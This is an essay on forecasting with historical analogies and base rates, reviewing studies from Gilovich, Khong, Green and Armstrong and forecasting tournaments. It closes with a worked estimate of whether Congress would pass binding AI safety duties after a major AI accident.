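Even irrelevant reminders of a past war can change what people want their government to do. In *Seeing the past in the present* (Gilovich, 1981), students read about an invented crisis in which a dictatorship threatened a small democratic neighbour, then said how the United States should respond. One version contained small reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars, and another contained reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. The details were irrelevant to the right policy, but students who read the Second World War version favoured a more forceful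 response. They didn't rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the other students did, so they were probably unaware of the influence.

A coincidence could affect forecasts about AI in the same way. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island for its data centres. If a Microsoft model caused a serious accident, journalists would probably compare it with the 1979 accident at the plant, although knowing where the company gets its electricity doesn't help predict how Congress would respond.

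Senior officials also lean on analogies when the stakes are high. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied how the American government decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Officials often cite history to defend a choice they have already made, but Khong argues that they also use it to think. A past case helped them decide what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake and which options might work. Three cases mattered most:

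- Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, suggested that retreat would lead to a bigger war.
- Korea, where American troops drove back a communist invasion in 1950, suggested that intervention could succeed if it didn't provoke China.
- Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated France in 1954, suggested that the United States might lose too.

American Foreign Relations' *The Munich Analogy* describes a meeting in July 1965 at which George Ball, a senior diplomat, opposed sending more troops to Vietnam. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador there, replied with a forecast from a single case: "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" Nobody at the meeting questioned the comparison, including the national security adviser, who often criticised other people's analogies.

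We can't tell good methods from bad ones by looking at a few famous decisions. Ball, who favoured the comparison with the French defeat, turned out to be closest to the truth, but that doesn't show he had a better method, because he was also arguing from one case that suited his position. A poor analogy can also accompany a decision that people later approve of. According to The New York Review of Books, the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May thought President Truman drew false analogies when he sent troops to South Korea, but they supported his initial decision.

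### Likenesses and differences

*The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) summarises a simple method from Neustadt and May's book *Thinking in Time*. The decision maker lists how a past case resembles the present one, how it differs, and what both lists imply, then does the same for several other cases. A forecaster comparing an AI accident with Three Mile Island would list the lack of an AI regulator as a difference, which would imply fewer new safety rules.

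Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, also warned that drawing lessons from a single case is dangerous. But a second case helps only if the forecaster is willing to learn from it. Jeffrey Record's essay on American foreign policy examined the harm done by relying too heavily on two cases, Munich and the Vietnam War. People usually cite Munich in favour of using force and Vietnam against it, so anyone who knows both can still choose the one that supports their view.

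The method also needs cases with a long enough record. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, they relied only on a comparison with Milford Haven in Wales. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

Neustadt and May's advice seems sensible, but they based it on case histories, which can't show whether people who follow the advice make more accurate forecasts.

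### Testing structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, who describe the Eastport case, turned similar advice into a procedure and tested it. (The journal version appeared in 2007.) Their method, called structured analogies, has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and, if possible, lists the ways it could end.
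2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar past cases as they can.
4. The expert lists likenesses and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule chosen in advance.

The last step matters because experts can otherwise list their cases and then ignore them. In the test, the rule was to use the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar as the forecast.

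The researchers used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. They included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover, and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. For each conflict, experts chose among three to six possible outcomes.

| Source of the forecast | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
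| Experts who recalled one case | 38% |
| Experts who recalled two or more cases | 56% |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Structured analogies did better on seven of the eight conflicts. The share of correct forecasts rose most for the dam, from 50% to 92%, but fell from 73% to 57% for the nurses' dispute. A forecaster who can think only of Three Mile Island resembles the experts who recalled one case. Those experts did only six points better than experts who used no procedure.

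Experts who listed several cases forecast better than those who listed one, but the results don't support the explanation that several cases average out each other's oddities. The rule used only the most similar case, even when an expert had listed several, and accuracy fell to 39% or 40% when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the cases. Experts who listed several may have found a better match by searching longer, or they may know more about the subject. The study can't separate these explanations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign experts to recall one case or several.

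They didn't randomly assign experts to the two methods either, and eight conflicts is a small sample. But they put experts who tried to use analogies and couldn't think of any in the unaided group, which worked against their own method because those experts did slightly better than the rest of that group.

The rule was also more accurate than the forecasts the experts made themselves after listing their cases (46% compared with 42%). In 22 instances, an expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of their own cases. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, while the rule would have got 45% right from the same cases. People with five or more years of experience in conflict management improved on chance slightly less than people with fewer.

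### Later tests on policies and projects

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested 55 experts' forecasts of how many people would take part in two government schemes in a European Union country, and how quickly. One scheme offered students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other offered parents free training in internet safety.

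Twenty of them used unaided judgement. Another 20 recalled and rated similar schemes, then made their own forecasts without a rule. Ten used the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The last five met for three hours in a restaurant, shared their analogies and agreed on a forecast.

| Method | Average error, as a share of the true value | Improvement on unaided judgement |
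|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 95% | – |
| Analogies without a rule | 87% | 8.4% |
| Delphi | 69% | 27% |
| Group meeting | 43% | 54.4% |

Analogies alone produced a small, uneven gain, reducing the error on three of the five questions and increasing it on the other two. This partly fits the earlier finding that experts use their own cases poorly unless they have to follow a rule. The experts also recalled an average of only about one case each per scheme.

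The group meeting's result, which looks much more impressive, comes from only one group. All five members were highly expert, compared with fewer than half of the people in the two larger groups. Before the discussion, their individual forecasts were already more accurate on every question than the average of the 20 people who worked alone with analogies. Choosing good experts therefore explains some of the 54.4%, and Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration.

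Analogies also did not reduce overconfidence. Each expert gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true answer. The ranges contained it 38% of the time for unaided experts and 36% of the time for experts who used analogies. People who forecast public reactions from a past accident should probably make their ranges much wider than feels natural.

*Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, by Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, reports a similar test in which 55 people with some relevant knowledge forecast the results of a disguised space mission. Analogies again beat unaided judgement, and group discussion increased the gain. The paper also cites a review by Armstrong and Green, who found that structured analogies cut errors by 40% on average in ten comparisons from three studies, almost five times the gain in the test on government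 schemes. Armstrong and Green invented the method, so they may be inclined to favour it, but they also tend to test the stricter version, which uses a rule.

Overall, following a procedure seems to help, particularly when people know several cases well and a rule produces the forecast. But even in the most favourable group, 40% of the forecasts were wrong.

### What tournaments show about base rates

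Much of the evidence on base rates comes from forecasting tournaments. IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, ran a series starting in 2010, with hundreds of questions about world events. The best-known team was the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. They scored forecasters by squaring the gap between each probability and what happened, which penalized confident mistakes especially heavily.

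The team randomly assigned some volunteers to a course of no more than an hour that taught them to find a reference class, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained ones in each of four years. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the tests of structured analogies, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from using base rates rather than from the rest of the course.

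*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) studied whether forecasters' written explanations could predict their accuracy. In one example, forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The second forecaster was using a comparison class, also called a reference class.

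The researchers trained a program to recognise comparison classes and applied it to 69,263 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters who used comparison classes more often tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the writing they measured, though it accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in accuracy. Among 485 paid forecasters in a later tournament, the correlation was 0.18.

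Forecasters who weighed opposing arguments also did better, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.20. A person who says "Three Mile Island led to a public backlash, but the fire at Browns Ferry didn't" is doing both.

This doesn't prove that using base rates made the forecasts more accurate, because skilled forecasters may simply write better explanations. Forecasters are also poor judges of their own habits. In the final year of the project, they could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. These ticks correlated only weakly (0.29) with the program's assessments, and their correlation with accuracy was less than half as strong as that of the assessments.

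Tournament questions are also easier because most had a deadline within a year and many concerned events with a long record, such as earthquakes or missile launches. A forecaster who asks how Congress would respond to the first AI disaster has no such record. Training teaches people to look for a reference class, but for reactor accidents the chance of a major new law ranged from 14% to 50%, depending on the class chosen.

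Subject knowledge may help here. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on every subject. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* reviews comparisons between top forecasters and subject experts. The forecasters seemed only slightly better, based on only a handful of studies. For a question about AI legislation, someone who knows how bills get through the Senate is probably worth consulting alongside someone who is good with base rates.

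### Forecasting public opinion

Predicting how opinion will move is a separate problem, and social scientists are not very good at it. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments on US trends, including support for the main parties, political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists received just over three years of monthly data and forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams forecast the next six months.

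The organisers compared the scientists with three simple methods: assuming the historical average, letting the latest figure drift at random, and extending a straight line. The scientists beat all three methods on only one of 12 trends in the first tournament and on five in the second. For political polarisation in the second tournament, extending a straight line produced about half the scientists' error. Overall, the scientists in the first tournament were no more accurate than 802 members of the public.

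Teams that used past data were more accurate than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simple statistical models beat complicated ones. Teams with experience in earlier tournaments also did better, as did those that had published research on the subject. The teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

These results are especially useful here because the first tournament began early in the pandemic. Many of the trends moved sharply in the first six months and then began returning to their earlier levels. The scientists' errors were larger in the first six months than in the second, apparently because they assumed the most recent figures would persist. Teams that had seen six months of pandemic data also forecast the following winter better than they had in May.

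Support for nuclear power also fell within days of the Three Mile Island accident and partly recovered by August. A sensible first guess for an AI accident is therefore that opinion will change sharply, then partly reverse within a year. Forecasters should replace that guess with real polls as soon as they have them, since even a few months of data seem to help more than a good theory.

The forecasters in all these tests were people, so the results don't show whether an AI system would choose or weigh past cases any better.

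### A complete forecast

Suppose an AI accident in the United States causes mass deaths or very large losses. Will Congress pass binding safety duties for frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, within two years? The research suggests fixing the terms first, using more than one case and letting a simple rule produce the number. The terms are:

- An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes without its developer or user intending it. Deliberate attacks don't count, because governments may respond to those mainly with police or military action.
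- Mass deaths means at least 100 people. Very large losses means at least $10 billion.
- A binding safety duty is a federal statute that requires frontier developers to test, secure or be able to shut down their models, with a penalty if they don't. Voluntary standards, reporting requirements and agency rules under older laws don't count.
- The bill has to become law within 24 months of the accident.

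The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but setting them in advance stops a forecaster from claiming success whatever Congress does.

We code Three Mile Island as a "no" because a state or local government could supply the emergency plan required by the 1980 law, in which case the company had nothing new to do. The case is hard to code because the law still sounds like a safety duty. Someone who used the accident as a simple template would put the chance of a law at 0% under our coding and 100% under the opposite one.

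A prior prevents these extremes if it comes from outside the history of reactors. Oil spills show how wide the range of reasonable priors is. Congress passed a major oil-pollution law within 17 months of the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, but passed no law on drilling safety in the two years after the much larger Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. The table below uses priors with means of 10%, 30% and 50% (Beta(1, 9), Beta(3, 7) and Beta(5, 5)) and counts Three Mile Island as one full observation.

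| Prior | Three Mile Island coded "no" | Three Mile Island coded "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 30% | 27% | 36% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% |

The coding of one obscure statute moves each forecast by nine points, which is a good reason not to stop at one case.

The table of eight reactor accidents gives a steadier answer, but it needs recoding for this question. Chernobyl becomes a "no" because the two treaties that followed it placed duties on governments, not on the companies or agencies that ran reactors. Fukushima stays a "yes" because Japan created a regulator that could hold every plant to stricter standards. With one "yes" in eight and each accident counted at full weight, the 30% prior, treated as 3 in 10, becomes (3 + 1) ÷ (10 + 8), or 22%.

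Full weight is far too much for AI. With the relevance weight of 0.1 suggested earlier for new rules, the forecast is:

(3 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ (10 + 0.1 × 8) = 3.1 ÷ 10.8 = 29%

So the eight accidents together lower the forecast by about one point. Three Mile Island alone, given the same weight, would lower it by less than half a point.

The last step is to adjust for the politics of 2026. Kingdon's three conditions for a new law are a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics. A disaster of this size would meet the first. Suppose that after a typical disaster there is a 50% chance that a proposal is ready and a 60% chance that politics favour it. Multiplying these gives 30%, close to the 29% above.

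For AI, a proposal is more likely to be ready, perhaps 80%, because members of Congress have already drafted several bills. The chance of favourable politics looks slightly lower than usual, perhaps 50%. The public favours regulation, but President Trump has opposed new limits and could veto a bill. If the accident happened in early 2027, he would be in office for nearly all of the two years. The administration might also prefer to use export controls or other existing powers, as it did in June 2026, which would give Congress less reason to pass a law.

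Multiplying 80% by 50% gives 40%, a third higher than the 30% for a typical disaster. Raising 29% by a third gives a final forecast of 38%. The same adjustment for all three priors and three possible weights gives this grid:

| Prior | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 38% | 35% | 30% |
| 50% | 63% | 57% | 44% |

The political estimates are guesses, and so are the priors. To see which guess matters most, we can start from 38% and change one input at a time:

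| Input changed | Range tried | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% to 50% | 14% to 63% |
| Chance that politics favour a law | 25% to 75% | 19% to 57% |
| Chance that a workable proposal is ready | 60% to 95% | 29% to 45% |
| Relevance weight | 0.1 to 1 | 38% to 30% |
| Accidents included | All eight, or only Chernobyl and Fukushima | 38% or 41% |
| Coding of Three Mile Island | "No" or "yes" | 38% or 40% |

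The result depends most on the prior, then on the state of politics. Most of the eight accidents were much smaller than the disaster in the question, which is a fair objection to using them, so the fifth row includes only Chernobyl and Fukushima, the two that clearly meet the threshold. Three Mile Island probably doesn't, since it killed nobody at the time and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. Leaving out the other six accidents makes little difference at a weight of 0.1.

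The relevance weight matters more to someone who has no firm view of how Congress behaves. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the forecast is 52% at a weight of 0.1 and 27% at full weight. Such a person would probably learn more by counting how often Congress passed a binding safety law within two years of a disaster than by arguing about how closely a reactor resembles an AI model. The count would cover all American disasters above a fixed threshold of deaths or losses, in any industry.
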